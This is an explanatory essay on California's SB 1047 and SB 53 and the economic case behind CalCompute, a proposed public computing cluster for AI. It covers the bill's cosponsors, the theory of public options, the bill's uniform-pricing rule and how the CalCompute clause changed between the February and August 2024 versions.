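# CalCompute as a public option for AI: the economic case within California's SB 1047

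## What were SB 1047 and CalCompute, and who was behind them?

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on the safety of very large AI models. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Most of the bill dealt with the precautions that companies training such models would have to take. It also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster on which startups, researchers and community groups could develop AI without owning the machines. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A 2025 law, SB 53, revived the CalCompute proposal, but California has not built the cluster.

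### Compute, and who has it

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers. Developers train it by running text through it, comparing its output with the text it should have produced, and adjusting the numbers to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of words, adjusting billions of numbers each time. This takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), working in parallel in data centres. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

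AI developers measure training compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of steps. Wiener set the main threshold in SB 1047 at 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. The largest models of early 2024 had probably used about a tenth of that, Wiener explained in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill. He added that developers keep using more because the average performance of models rises predictably with training compute, though performance on any one task is harder to forecast.

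The final text of the bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster of exactly that size would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. Real clusters run well below that maximum, and at 40 percent of it, the same run would take about a month. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, estimates that such a run would cost over $100 million.

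Very few organisations can pay that. The Judiciary Committee's staff quoted a March 2024 Washington Post article reporting that Meta planned to acquire 350,000 GPUs, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 for all its work. The comparison is a little unfair, since it sets a whole company's planned purchases against the GPUs of one research group rather than all of Stanford. The same article noted that universities led in producing significant machine learning models in 2014, but that in 2022 industry produced 32 and academics produced three. Companies' stockpiles have since grown, and Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) described Meta, Microsoft and xAI as holding hundreds of thousands or even millions of GPUs.

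Those who cannot buy the chips can rent them from a cloud provider, a company that owns data centres and sells time on its machines over the internet. Customers send in code and data and pay for the number of chips and hours they use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest providers, and California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for CalCompute, puts their combined share of the world cloud market at two-thirds. Renting spares a startup the cost of building a data centre, but a large training run is still expensive. The final bill set its $100 million threshold in rental terms, and developers were to calculate the figure from the average market price of cloud compute.

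CalCompute would have been a cloud of this kind with a public body in the provider's place.

### The bill, from introduction to veto

SB 1047 would have required the developer of a "covered model", generally one that exceeded both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost, to write and follow a safety plan before training began. The developer would also have had to keep the ability to shut the model down, test whether it could cause or enable "critical harm", and withhold it from the public if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harm included a biological weapon that causes mass casualties, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. The summary in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) also lists yearly outside audits, protection for employees who report problems, enforcement by the state's Attorney General, and a duty on operators of large computing clusters to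 check customers who rent enough compute to train a covered model. The final version of the bill also directed the state to draw up a plan for the CalCompute cluster, but only once the legislature funded it.

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. Wiener then amended it heavily in August, after months of argument with AI companies and researchers. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August, 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it the next day, 30 to 9. (Slightly different numbers also circulate. On the days of the votes, Wiener's office gave 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*; the later record has the counts given here.)

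Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it applied strict standards to large systems whether or not people used them for anything risky, according to KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*. The legislature did not override the veto by the 30 November deadline.

### Three cosponsors

SB 1047 had three outside organisations as cosponsors. In the US Congress only legislators cosponsor bills, but in California the term also covers organisations that formally back a bill and work on it with the legislator who carries it.

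The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. The Center was best known for its one-sentence public statement in 2023 that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Action Fund's argument for SB 1047 followed from that statement. In the letter that the Judiciary Committee's staff quoted, it warned that the next generation of models might have new and dangerous capabilities, and cited evaluators who could no longer assume that such models would be unable to cause catastrophe.

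Encode Justice was a youth organisation. Its founder and president, Sneha Revanur, described the bill as protection for "our generation and future generations" and was pleased that it included young people's input. The organisation's positions were close to the Action Fund's. In its letter to the committee, it argued for testing before release, security against hackers, limits on dangerous capabilities and monitoring of models in use, and stressed that small startups would face none of these burdens.

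The third cosponsor, Economic Security California Action (ESCA Action), raised a different concern, market power. In the passage of its letter that the committee's staff quoted, it argued that AI is one of the most concentrated markets in America because Amazon, Google and Microsoft control access to both cloud computing and large models. It added that these companies own both suppliers and competitors of AI developers, so they can offer better prices or deals to firms they favour, which puts startups that none of them owns at a disadvantage from the beginning.

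### Where the economic case came from

ESCA Action, which did not start out as an AI group, is an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action. That group is the advocacy side of the Economic Security Project, a national organisation that Chris Hughes, Natalie Foster and Dorian Warren launched in 2016. Hughes co-founded Facebook. Foster had been digital director of Organizing for America, Barack Obama's political organisation, according to the Aspen Institute's *Natalie Foster*.

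For its first three years the project worked mainly on guaranteed income, meaning regular cash payments with no work requirement and no limits on how people spend them. In 2017 Michael Tubbs, then mayor of Stockton, California, announced the first pilot the project backed, according to Economic Security Project's *Timeline*; payments there started in February 2019. California has had more than 60 such pilots since 2018, according to Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income*. The organisation also lobbied for larger tax credits for families, in Washington and in state capitals.

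The project took up fighting monopoly as its second cause in 2019. That year Hughes published an article in the New York Times calling for the breakup of Facebook, the company that had made him rich. In October the project started a $10 million Anti-Monopoly Fund, which Inside Philanthropy's *Anti-Monopoly Money* (2019) described as an addition to the project's work on guaranteed income. The fund was to give money to groups already campaigning against concentrated corporate power in technology and other industries.

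Economic Security Project's *Anti-Monopoly Fund to take on corporate influence and rebuild civic power* (2019) lists that fund's early partners as the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, Omidyar Network, the Hewlett Foundation, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, the Knight Foundation, Way to Win and Justice Catalyst. Hewlett's share was $650,000 over twelve months, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Hopewell Fund* (2019). These grants came more than four years before SB 1047 and went to a national fund that was due to close in March 2021. They show who supported the organisation's turn against monopoly, but not who paid for ESCA Action's work on the bill.

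The California branch took up both causes. Economic Security Project's *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State* describes campaigns there against large mergers, restrictive contracts and Big Tech. It also describes support for public options, a third line of work and the one most relevant to CalCompute.

A public option is a good or service that government offers alongside private sellers, without replacing them. Public libraries, for example, lend books that people can also buy from bookshops. By the time of SB 1047, the Economic Security Project had championed other public options, including Direct File and CalRx. Direct File, piloted in 2024, was a free service from the federal tax authority that let people file their returns without paying a private company. CalRx is California's programme to supply essential medicines at low prices. When ESCA Action proposed that the state offer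 compute, it was applying the same approach to a new market.

Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, did the most to bring that remedy into the AI debate. Olle began as a lawyer, then moved into state and local campaigns on toxic chemicals and pesticides, hunger, and the number of women in politics. Computer Says Maybe's *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?*, a 2024 podcast interview, credits Olle with contributing to the CalCompute part of the bill and introduces the idea as a "public library for compute".

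Olle's organisation and Wiener, the bill's author, emphasised different parts of the bill from the start. Wiener's office opened its announcement with safety standards for the largest systems and came to CalCompute after them. ESCA Action announced the bill under the headline *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), and mentioned safety testing as something the bill would also do. In the release, Olle complained that "a handful of corporate actors" dominate the AI market, and that people with good ideas in science or medicine lack the computing power to pursue them. After the Senate vote in May, Economic Security California Action (2024) again put CalCompute directly under its headline, though Olle's statement this time gave safety rules and the public cluster roughly equal space.

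By late August the group's emphasis had shifted. In its release on the Assembly vote, *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), Olle accused Big Tech of having put profits ahead of both safety and the public interest for decades. The accusation connects the economic and safety complaints, implying that the companies are careless because they are powerful and answer to nobody. This is a different argument from the one that startups need cheaper chips.

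Others besides ESCA Action wanted wider access to compute, but among the three cosponsors, the claim that a few companies hold too much power over AI, and that a public alternative is part of the answer, came mainly from ESCA Action. Wiener promoted CalCompute as a way to let startups, researchers and community groups take part in developing large AI systems, and said their participation would help align those systems with the needs of Californian communities. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, welcomed the prospect of making AI innovation accessible to academics and startups. The Judiciary Committee's staff expressed their own concern about the shrinking role of universities. Wanting researchers to have more chips doesn't require any view about monopoly. When the bill reached the governor's desk, Calvin and the representative of Encode Justice praised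 its safeguards, while Olle spoke of holding Big Tech accountable for "outsized influence and unchecked power".

SB 1047 therefore aimed both to prevent catastrophic harm, by putting duties on the few companies able to train the most powerful models, and to weaken the hold of a few large companies on AI, by giving more people the compute to build it. These groups of companies overlap, which made the alliance fairly natural. But a plan to help more people build large AI systems does not obviously belong in the same bill as rules that treat the largest of those systems as potentially catastrophic.

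## What did the advocates mean by a public option for AI?

ESCA Action did not at first call CalCompute a public option. In its February 2024 release on SB 1047, Economic Security California Action called it a "public cloud", which was a confusing choice of words. As Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, noted about a federal bill, "public cloud" also covers privately owned clouds that rent to a wide range of customers, and Amazon's is one of those. (Ganesh Sitaraman is a law professor at Vanderbilt University whose work on public options the campaign later cited. Alex Pascal is a former White House official.)

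The phrase "public option" appeared a month later in Politico's *How States Can Keep Big Tech from Dominating AI* (2024), an opinion article that the Economic Security Project also posted on its own site. ESCA Action was using the term by August 2024, and it was the usual description of CalCompute by September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53. Calling CalCompute a public option set a higher standard than calling it a public cloud, because a public option has to be something people could choose instead of the private service.

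### How the argument grew

Most of the argument was already in the February release, where Olle complained about market dominance and lack of access. Olle also argued that AI built to serve the public, rather than to win a market, could not rely on the business practices that corporations have used to gather power and profit, and that such AI would be a "safeguard" against that kind of abuse.

In May, after the Senate vote, Economic Security California Action said CalCompute would serve researchers, academics and startups "who do not have hundreds of millions to invest" and would enable innovation and competition. In an August statement for the group, Olle focused instead on who makes decisions about AI, saying Newsom should sign the bill so that a few chief executives and their investors could not use their wealth to decide "what's safe and beneficial" for millions of people.

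Newsom vetoed the bill. In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Olle first lamented the loss of the safety rules and mentioned wider access only near the end. Natalie Foster, the president of the Economic Security Project, returned to the economic case in a January 2025 guest essay for CalMatters, *If California actually wants to lead on AI*, which is the fullest version of that case. Foster described CalCompute as a proposal "hidden in the bill" that would have disrupted the tech giants' control of compute. She asked readers to imagine a publicly funded and publicly run network of supercomputers for government agencies and researchers, as well as for entrepreneurs who can't afford current prices.

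Advocates made their boldest claims about the market in September 2025, although SB 53 only set up a group to plan the cluster. Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) promised that CalCompute would "disrupt concentration" of infrastructure that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold. On the day of the signing, Olle welcomed a "public option for computing power" in the group's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025). *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), from the national Economic Security Project, went further and predicted that CalCompute would "dilute this concentrated market".

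### The premises and the evidence for them

Neither Olle nor Foster ever set the case out as a formal argument, but their statements are consistent enough to assemble one:

1. A few companies control compute.
2. Access to compute decides who can build AI.
3. The companies that own compute build for profit and market power.
4. A public supplier would widen access and serve needs that private firms neglect.
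5. So the state should supply compute.

The advocates mostly supported their claim that a few companies control compute by naming the companies. Foster named Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as did both organisations in September 2025. Economic Security California Action's *Building a Tech Economy That Works for All Californians* (2026) later stated that four companies operate 67 percent of the cloud infrastructure behind AI tools. California Compute had attributed about the same share to three. Both figures cover cloud infrastructure in general, which also runs websites and payroll systems, and they leave out companies like Meta that buy chips for their own use.

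The Politico account was more careful because it described the supply chain layer by layer. Many AI applications are built on a smaller number of large models. Three companies dominate the cloud services that run those models. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures them, and only ASML makes the machines TSMC needs. This is good evidence of concentration but awkward for CalCompute, because a public cloud would have to buy its chips from the most concentrated part of the chain.

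The advocates cited the cost of compute as evidence that it decides who can build AI. Foster argued that nobody can build an advanced model without massive computing power, which makes it a barrier to entry for small and midsized startups. That is true, but it doesn't show that access to compute would be enough, because startups would also need data and skilled staff. Sitaraman and Pascal called hiring "critical" to any public effort. The advocates also used "build" loosely. Training a covered model cost over $100 million, while adapting an existing model to read medical scans costs a small fraction of that. A cluster far too small to train a covered model might be large enough to adapt an existing one, and the advocates' statements don't specify which they meant.

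Olle cited Big Tech's general record as evidence of private owners' motives. Between February 2024 and September 2025, neither organisation named a medical or disaster-response project that had failed for lack of compute. Sitaraman and Pascal offered slightly better evidence, contrasting the billions of dollars that companies have spent on choosing which videos and advertisements people see with the far smaller effort put into improving veterans' benefits, "because that's not where the money is".

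That example also separates two complaints that the advocates treated as one. The first is that powerful companies mistreat rivals, for instance when a cloud provider that sells its own AI models charges competing developers more. The second is that companies neglect unprofitable work. More competition might stop the mistreatment, but it wouldn't reduce the neglect, because an unprofitable tool for veterans would still have no buyer if fifty companies rented out chips instead of three.

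Foster cited three precedents to show that a public supplier would do better: Empire AI, a $400 million computing centre that New York State set up with a group of universities; the United Kingdom's AI Research Resource, which gives British researchers access to supercomputers; and the United Arab Emirates' investments in cloud infrastructure. Four months later, *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) sorted such programmes into four types, and none of Foster's examples counts as a public option for compute under that scheme.

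- In outsourced provision, the government gets AI resources from private companies. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US federal programme, relies mainly on donations from firms such as Amazon and OpenAI.
- In networked collaboration, the government pays and universities or research institutes run the machines. Empire AI is the model case. Only members of its consortium can use it, and the British programme has the same kind of restriction.
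- In state-corporate fusion, the government acts through companies that it owns or influences, as in China. The Emirates have relied on private firms for compute, and members of the royal families are major investors in AI.
- In a public option, the government funds and runs the service itself, alongside private ones. The example for compute is Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, which is open to commercial users as well as public researchers.

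CalCompute could become either a public option or a networked collaboration. Sitaraman and Parek compared it to Empire AI because the plan was to host it at the University of California if possible. But a university cluster that rented time to any California startup would look more like Japan's. Which one it becomes depends on who can use it, and SB 53 left that decision to the planning group.

The premise that a public supplier would serve neglected needs has another gap. Public ownership removes the supplier's profit motive but not the customer's, and a startup using a public cluster is still trying to make money. Whether neglected work gets done depends on how the cluster's managers choose projects, and the advocates said very little about that.

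For a long time, advocates did not explain why public need called for public ownership, when California could instead give researchers vouchers to spend at Amazon. Economic Security California Action addressed this in April 2026, warning against turning CalCompute into a "subsidized pipeline for Big Tech cloud providers". It said federal science programmes already pay for researchers' time on Amazon's and Google's servers, although renting costs far more than owning the machines. The bill's text had already called for ownership. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" among CalCompute's required components.

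### Where the theory came from

The general idea of a public option comes from Sitaraman and Anne Alstott, a law professor at Yale, whose book *The Public Option* was published in 2019. Under their definition, which the Roosevelt Institute's *The Public Options Tool Kit* quotes, a public option provides an important service at a reasonable cost and coexists with private sellers. Most Americans know the phrase from arguments about health insurance. *Politics, Policy, and Public Options* (Sitaraman and Alstott, 2021), a later collection of essays, also applied the idea to swimming pools and schools.

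Sitaraman and Alstott mainly objected to the habit of paying people to buy from the market through vouchers and tax breaks. In *Reviving Public Action*, a reply to a critic of the book, they complained that liberals as well as conservatives had come to turn to such subsidies first. ESCA Action's hostility to cloud vouchers therefore fits the theory quite closely. In the same reply, they distinguish two kinds of public option. A baseline option, such as Social Security, gives everyone a basic amount and lets them buy more. A competitive option, such as the post office, offers a service that customers can also buy from a private company like FedEx.

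CalCompute could only be a competitive option, not a baseline one, since nobody proposed giving every Californian a yearly allowance of chip time. Even as a competitive option, it would not meet the part of the definition in that reply that calls public options "universal", because a cluster with a limited number of chips cannot serve everyone.

The second source was antimonopoly law. In October 2023, four months before SB 1047, Sitaraman and Narechania (2023), in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, complained that people who wanted to regulate AI had paid little attention to its market structure, even though parts of the supply chain were already highly concentrated. (Tejas Narechania is a law professor at Berkeley.) The full argument followed in a law review article. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*,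 proposed four sets of tools:

- industrial policy, for example on the supply of chips;
- the rules that governments have long applied to railways and telephone networks, such as bans on owning both the network and the businesses that depend on it, or duties to charge all customers alike;
- public options;
- cooperatives, whose users own them.

A public option, they explained, works on prices and quality by giving customers somewhere else to go. If a private company raises its prices or lets its service decline, it risks losing business to the public one. The pressure also runs the other way, and for this they had some evidence: Minneapolis's public waste collection became more efficient after the city introduced direct competition from private collectors. (They write at one point that a public option sets a price "floor", but the effect they describe is closer to a ceiling.)

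They expected a public cloud to increase competition only "marginally", but thought it could keep compute affordable for researchers whose goals differ from those of private firms. They presented it as a complement or alternative to rules about ownership and pricing, which they discussed at greater length. In their discussion of cooperatives, they also suggested a research cloud that nonprofits, government and universities would own together. This is fairly close to Politico's description of CalCompute as a service that universities and research labs would run.

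It is hard to establish how much of this reached ESCA Action before SB 1047. The group's 2024 releases on the bill cite no scholarship. Later connections are documented. Foster's essay credits Sitaraman with expertise on public options for AI, and Sitaraman and Parek thank Olle in the acknowledgements of their survey, which grew out of a conference that the Economic Security Project co-hosted.

ESCA Action also came to treat public compute as one of several antimonopoly tools. In April 2025, Olle promoted SB 53 alongside a bill against price-fixing software, and the group called CalCompute a "public alternative to Big Tech" in its release (Economic Security California Action, 2025). A year later, its agenda paired CalCompute with two bills against monopoly. One would let California act against a single dominant firm, whereas existing state law covers only collusion between firms. The other,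 by Wiener, would stop the largest digital platforms from favouring their own products.

### Highways, post offices and broadband

Foster called compute the highway system of the AI revolution, and cited the Postal Service and broadband as public investments that had benefited everyone. These comparisons describe quite different kinds of institutions.

American highways are mostly free to use and open to almost anyone with a driving licence. By Sitaraman and Alstott's definition, though, they are barely a public option, because there are so few private networks for them to coexist with. Free access works tolerably well for roads because one more car usually makes very little difference to other drivers. But while one team is using a chip, nobody else can use it. If CalCompute were free, it would almost certainly attract more requests than it could handle, and its managers would have to choose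 among them. The "public library" comparison from the SB 1047 campaign has the same problem, though libraries have a familiar solution in the waiting list.

The Postal Service fits the theory much better, and Sitaraman and Alstott use it as an example. Customers pay, a stamp costs the same whether the letter goes across town or to Alaska, and the service has to deliver to every address. It has a legal monopoly on ordinary letters but competes with private companies for parcels. A public cloud run this way would publish its prices, serve any customer and compete directly with Amazon. Equal prices would protect a startup from favouritism, but they would do little for a graduate student with no budget.

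In an interview with Sitaraman and Alstott, The American Prospect raised an episode from their book in which private competitors persuaded Congress to limit the Postal Service's ability to innovate. If a public cloud took significant business from Amazon, Amazon would have a reason to seek similar limits from California's legislature.

Unlike the other examples, broadband is something most Americans buy from private companies. Economic Security California Action describes two state programmes for it. Under a $6 billion package from 2021, California is building an open-access "middle-mile" network, the trunk lines between local networks and the wider internet, so that more companies can compete for customers. A separate pilot subsidises internet service for an estimated 1.7 million eligible households. If CalCompute followed the middle-mile model, the state would supply computing power wholesale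 to companies that sell finished services. The subsidy model would help people pay for private clouds, which the group says CalCompute must avoid.

### Startups, research and corporate power

The advocates used "public option" for three aims, each of which would need a different computing cluster: helping startups compete, supporting public-interest research, and checking the power of large companies.

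A startup needs a lot of chips for weeks or months at a price it can afford, and it needs permission to keep the profits. A university team studying wildfire smoke may need far fewer chips, but it probably can't pay, so someone has to judge its proposal. The cluster could be worth building for these users even if it took no customers from Amazon.

Checking corporate power is harder, because it requires some effect on the companies themselves. The usual idea is a public cluster large and open enough that the companies' paying customers could credibly threaten to leave. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that even a cluster only the government could use would add some competition, because an agency that can do the work itself can turn down a bad offer. That seems right, but such a cluster would mainly strengthen the government's own bargaining position, and a startup negotiating with Microsoft would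 gain little from it.

The argument that CalCompute would help research is the easiest to make, while the argument that it would check corporate power is the most ambitious and has the least support. The opinion article in Politico sensibly puts researchers, scientists and students first, then adds that CalCompute might "eventually" bring "a little competition" to the cloud market if it had enough scale and funding. It also concedes that both CalCompute and Empire AI would need a lot more money. In their September 2025 announcements, the advocates dropped this caution and wrote of disruption and dilution instead of a little competition.

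Foster's essay has the same tension. Foster wrote that CalCompute would disrupt the tech giants' hold on compute, but also that it "wouldn't replace private providers" and would be "complementary" to them. These claims are consistent if "complementary" only means that the private clouds would stay in business. But Foster also described the users as people whom private prices now exclude. If CalCompute served only them, Amazon would lose no customers and have no reason to cut its prices. Sitaraman and Alstott allow for both roles by defining a public option as an "alternative or supplement" to private ones. A supplement is enough to help a researcher without money, but it doesn't put pressure on Amazon as an alternative would.

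Economists don't take that pressure for granted. Kang (2023), in *The Public Option and Optimal Redistribution*, quotes Sitaraman and Alstott's claim about it as the advocates' side of the question. Kang writes that people who use a public option clearly benefit, but that its effect on everyone else depends on what happens to private prices. A sceptical reply to the book in Economics21 raises the worry that a public option would make it harder for new private firms to win customers, and so reduce the disruptive innovation they usually bring. In cloud computing, those firms would be the smaller companies that compete with Amazon to rent out chips. This objection applies only to a large cluster that sells at a discount, which is also the kind that could check corporate power.

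By April 2026, ESCA Action had narrowed the aim without saying so explicitly. It still listed startups and small businesses among those who suffer from dependence on Big Tech. But when it recommended funding CalCompute fully, it named university researchers and state agencies as the users, who would get computing power without committing to a single private vendor. It cited Empire AI as the model, by then a ten-year, $500 million programme, and praised it for giving academics access to better hardware. This plan is reasonable, though much smaller than the one in Foster's essay.

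### Public compute as a safety measure

CalCompute's official purpose changed as well. An early version of SB 1047, which CalMatters reproduces, would have had the state hire consultants to create a cluster whose "primary focus" was research into the safe and secure deployment of large AI models. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* (2025), the law that Newsom signed, instead calls for a plan for a cluster to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", which makes safety one of four aims rather than the main one. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee staff, the cluster was to pursue these aims by supporting research and innovation that benefit the public and by expanding access to computing power, which is much closer to what ESCA Action had wanted all along.

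Wiener kept using the older description. In a statement to the committee in April 2025, he said CalCompute would conduct research into the safe and secure deployment of large models, and he presented it and the whistleblower protections as two parts of one approach to responsible innovation. The passage the staff quoted from the three cosponsors' joint letter discusses only whistleblowers.

Olle linked compute to safety through market concentration. Before the Assembly sent SB 53 back to the Senate, Olle said in the Economic Security California Action release that "innovation and public safety are at risk" when a handful of giants control a market. Olle called this a lesson of history but gave no example, and did not explain how a public cluster would make those companies more careful. Narechania and Sitaraman make a narrower claim, that problems such as bias and poor privacy may come partly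 from market structure. That is plausible, since a company has less reason to fix customers' complaints if they can't leave. But it is not obvious that the same reasoning extends to biological weapons or attacks on power grids, the dangers Wiener wrote most of SB 1047 to address.

Sitaraman and Pascal come closer to addressing those dangers. They regard the existential risks of AI as remote but not negligible, and conclude that the US government should be at the forefront of safety research, with its own computers and expert staff. On that view, a public cluster is valuable because researchers could use it to study powerful models without depending on the companies that make them. The cluster would need to be large enough for that work, but it would not need to reduce Amazon's share of the cloud market.

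## How much of the economic case was in the bill?

When Wiener introduced SB 1047, it contained two measures against the power of large technology companies. One was CalCompute. The other, which got much less attention, would have required cloud providers and the developers of the largest models to publish their prices and charge similar customers alike. By the time the legislature passed the bill in August, it no longer included the price rule, and it required only a plan for the CalCompute cluster.

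### CalCompute in February and in August

The bill Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024 directed California's Department of Technology to hire consultants to create the cluster. The text both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), instead assigned a new consortium to write a framework for creating the cluster. The consortium would be part of the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which includes the Department of Technology.

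| | February 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Consultants to the Department of Technology | A consortium of 14 members in GovOps |
| Task | Create the cluster | Write a framework for creating it |
| Purpose | Mainly research into the safe deployment of large models, and equitable innovation | "Safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI, through research that benefits the public and wider access to compute |
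| Home of the cluster | Not specified | University of California, if possible |
| Study of the cloud market | Dominant providers, their relative computing power, costs and pricing models | California's public, private and nonprofit cloud infrastructure |
| Who may take private donations | Department of Technology | University of California, if it hosts the cluster |
| Reports to the legislature | Every year | One, by 1 January 2026 |
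| When the clause takes effect | Once a budget act provides money | Once a budget act provides money |

The condition about money was in the bill from the start, so the August amendments did not take funding away from the project. Under the February version, consultants would also have begun by planning. The bill listed seven matters for them to evaluate, including which projects to support, which partners the state would need, and how much computing capacity California could call on in an emergency. Neither version specified how many chips CalCompute would have, what it would cost or what it would charge.

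The August version was still weaker in an important way, because funding it would have produced only a report. The February text required the department to have the cluster created once the legislature provided the money. Under the August text, the legislature would have had to act again before anyone built anything. The deadline was also tight. California's budget year begins on 1 July, so unless the legislature amended the budget midyear, the consortium would have received its first money in the summer of 2025 and had about six months to finish the report.

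In other respects, the amendments brought CalCompute closer to what ESCA Action wanted. The August text had the broader statement of purpose that SB 53 later used and, like the February text, required public ownership. The preference for the University of California followed a promise Wiener made in June, according to a staff analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024).

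The list of people who would design the cluster also changed. In February it included "private sector stakeholders", so a large cloud company could have advised the state on setting up a competitor. The August list instead had places for academics, national laboratories, unions, ethicists and consumer advocates. Technical experts from the companies could still have joined, but the bill no longer listed the companies themselves. The Secretary of GovOps, whom the governor appoints, would have chosen eight of the fourteen members, and the leaders of the two houses would have chosen three each.

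The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and supported the bill, warned the California Senate Judiciary Committee that donations to CalCompute would probably come from the same companies that the bill regulated. A cluster that depended on their gifts might serve their interests, and the state might hesitate to regulate its donors. The institute recommended limiting donors' influence and favoring public funds. The final text included no such limits, but it would have required the consortium to describe any proposed contracts or partnerships with technology companies and show that they were compatible with public ownership.

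### The rule on prices

Section 22605 of the introduced bill applied to any developer that sold access to a covered model and to anyone who operated a computing cluster. Both had to provide a "transparent, uniform, publicly available price schedule", and neither could engage in "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" when deciding what to charge or whom to serve.

Section 22605 would have imposed one of the railway-style duties that Narechania and Sitaraman favoured. It answered the complaint that a cloud provider that owns part of one AI developer can quietly charge a rival developer more to rent its chips. Under the section, if both developers wanted a thousand chips of the same type for a month, both would have paid the published price.

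The California Senate Judiciary Committee staff treated this rule and CalCompute together, as the bill's two responses to "market dynamics". The passage they quoted from ESCA Action's letter, which complained about favoured firms, was in fact an argument for the price rule. Wiener defended the rule similarly, as a way to give small startups the same opportunities as larger players.

The pricing rule covered more customers than the bill's safety provisions did. A cluster operator had to check only customers who used enough compute to train a covered model, but the price schedule applied to everyone who rented time on the cluster, including a startup with eight chips. The rule's section on models applied only to those above the bill's threshold, and Wiener believed that none existed yet.

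The rule also had large gaps. The duty to charge customers the same price applied "at a given level of quality and quantity", which left room for bulk discounts. A provider could have published a very low price for fifty thousand chips, knowing that only its own affiliate would order that many. The rule did not limit how high prices could go, as long as they were the same for everyone. The ban on "unlawful" discrimination added little, since it covered only conduct that was already illegal. The bill also did not define "noncompetitive activity".

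Enforcement was weak too. Only the Attorney General could sue. The civil penalty was a percentage of the cost of developing "the covered model", which makes sense for a developer that skipped its safety tests. But if a cloud provider overcharged a startup, it is hard to see which model's cost a court would have used. The court could have awarded the startup damages, but it could have issued an injunction only in response to "harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". It is unclear whether losing money to an unfair price would have counted as "harm".

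Strictly uniform pricing would have prevented cloud companies from giving universities free or discounted computing time. By the California Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 2 April, the bill had an exception that let cluster operators offer free, discounted or preferential access to public bodies, academic institutions and noncommercial research. The exception did not cover startups, so they would have received equal treatment but no special help.

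Even with these gaps, the rule had a great advantage over CalCompute because it did not depend on a budget. If Newsom had signed the February version, the state would still have had to fund a cluster, but the duty to publish prices would have become law without another vote.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote much of the bill in June but kept the price rule and its April exception, according to the staff summary of the rewritten version. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), a transcript of the 18 June hearing, records Wiener giving competition and innovation as the first of the bill's two purposes. Wiener listed "pricing transparency for compute" among the measures that favoured competition. Wiener said it would give startups a chance of getting access to compute, and that CalCompute would be an "equalizer".

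ESCA Action had argued for the price rule in writing, but its witness that day did not mention either measure. Ari Kagan, the founder of a startup that used AI to help nonprofits build donation software, spoke instead about safety, citing attacks on the power grid and another pandemic. Each witness had only two minutes, so the omission may not mean much.

The final text skips section 22605, going from section 22604, on customer checks, to section 22606, on penalties. The legislature published four amended versions after the June hearing, dated 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The 20 June version should reflect the committee's rewrite, which kept the price rule. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a comparison of the 22 August version with the final one, shows the words that the 22 August amendments struck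 out, and the price rule is not among them. The legislature must therefore have removed the rule earlier, most likely on 3 July or 19 August.

It is unclear why the rule was deleted. It had nothing to do with catastrophic harm and would have affected some of the richest companies in California, so it may have been easy to give up while Wiener was trying to get the safety provisions through, though this is a guess.

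### Checks on customers and duties on developers

The bill's safety rules also covered compute. They required operators of large clusters to check their customers, and unlike the price rule, this requirement was in both versions. The checks resembled the "know your customer" duties of banks, which are meant to stop criminals from moving money anonymously. Wiener told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the checks would help prevent "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries" from misusing AI.

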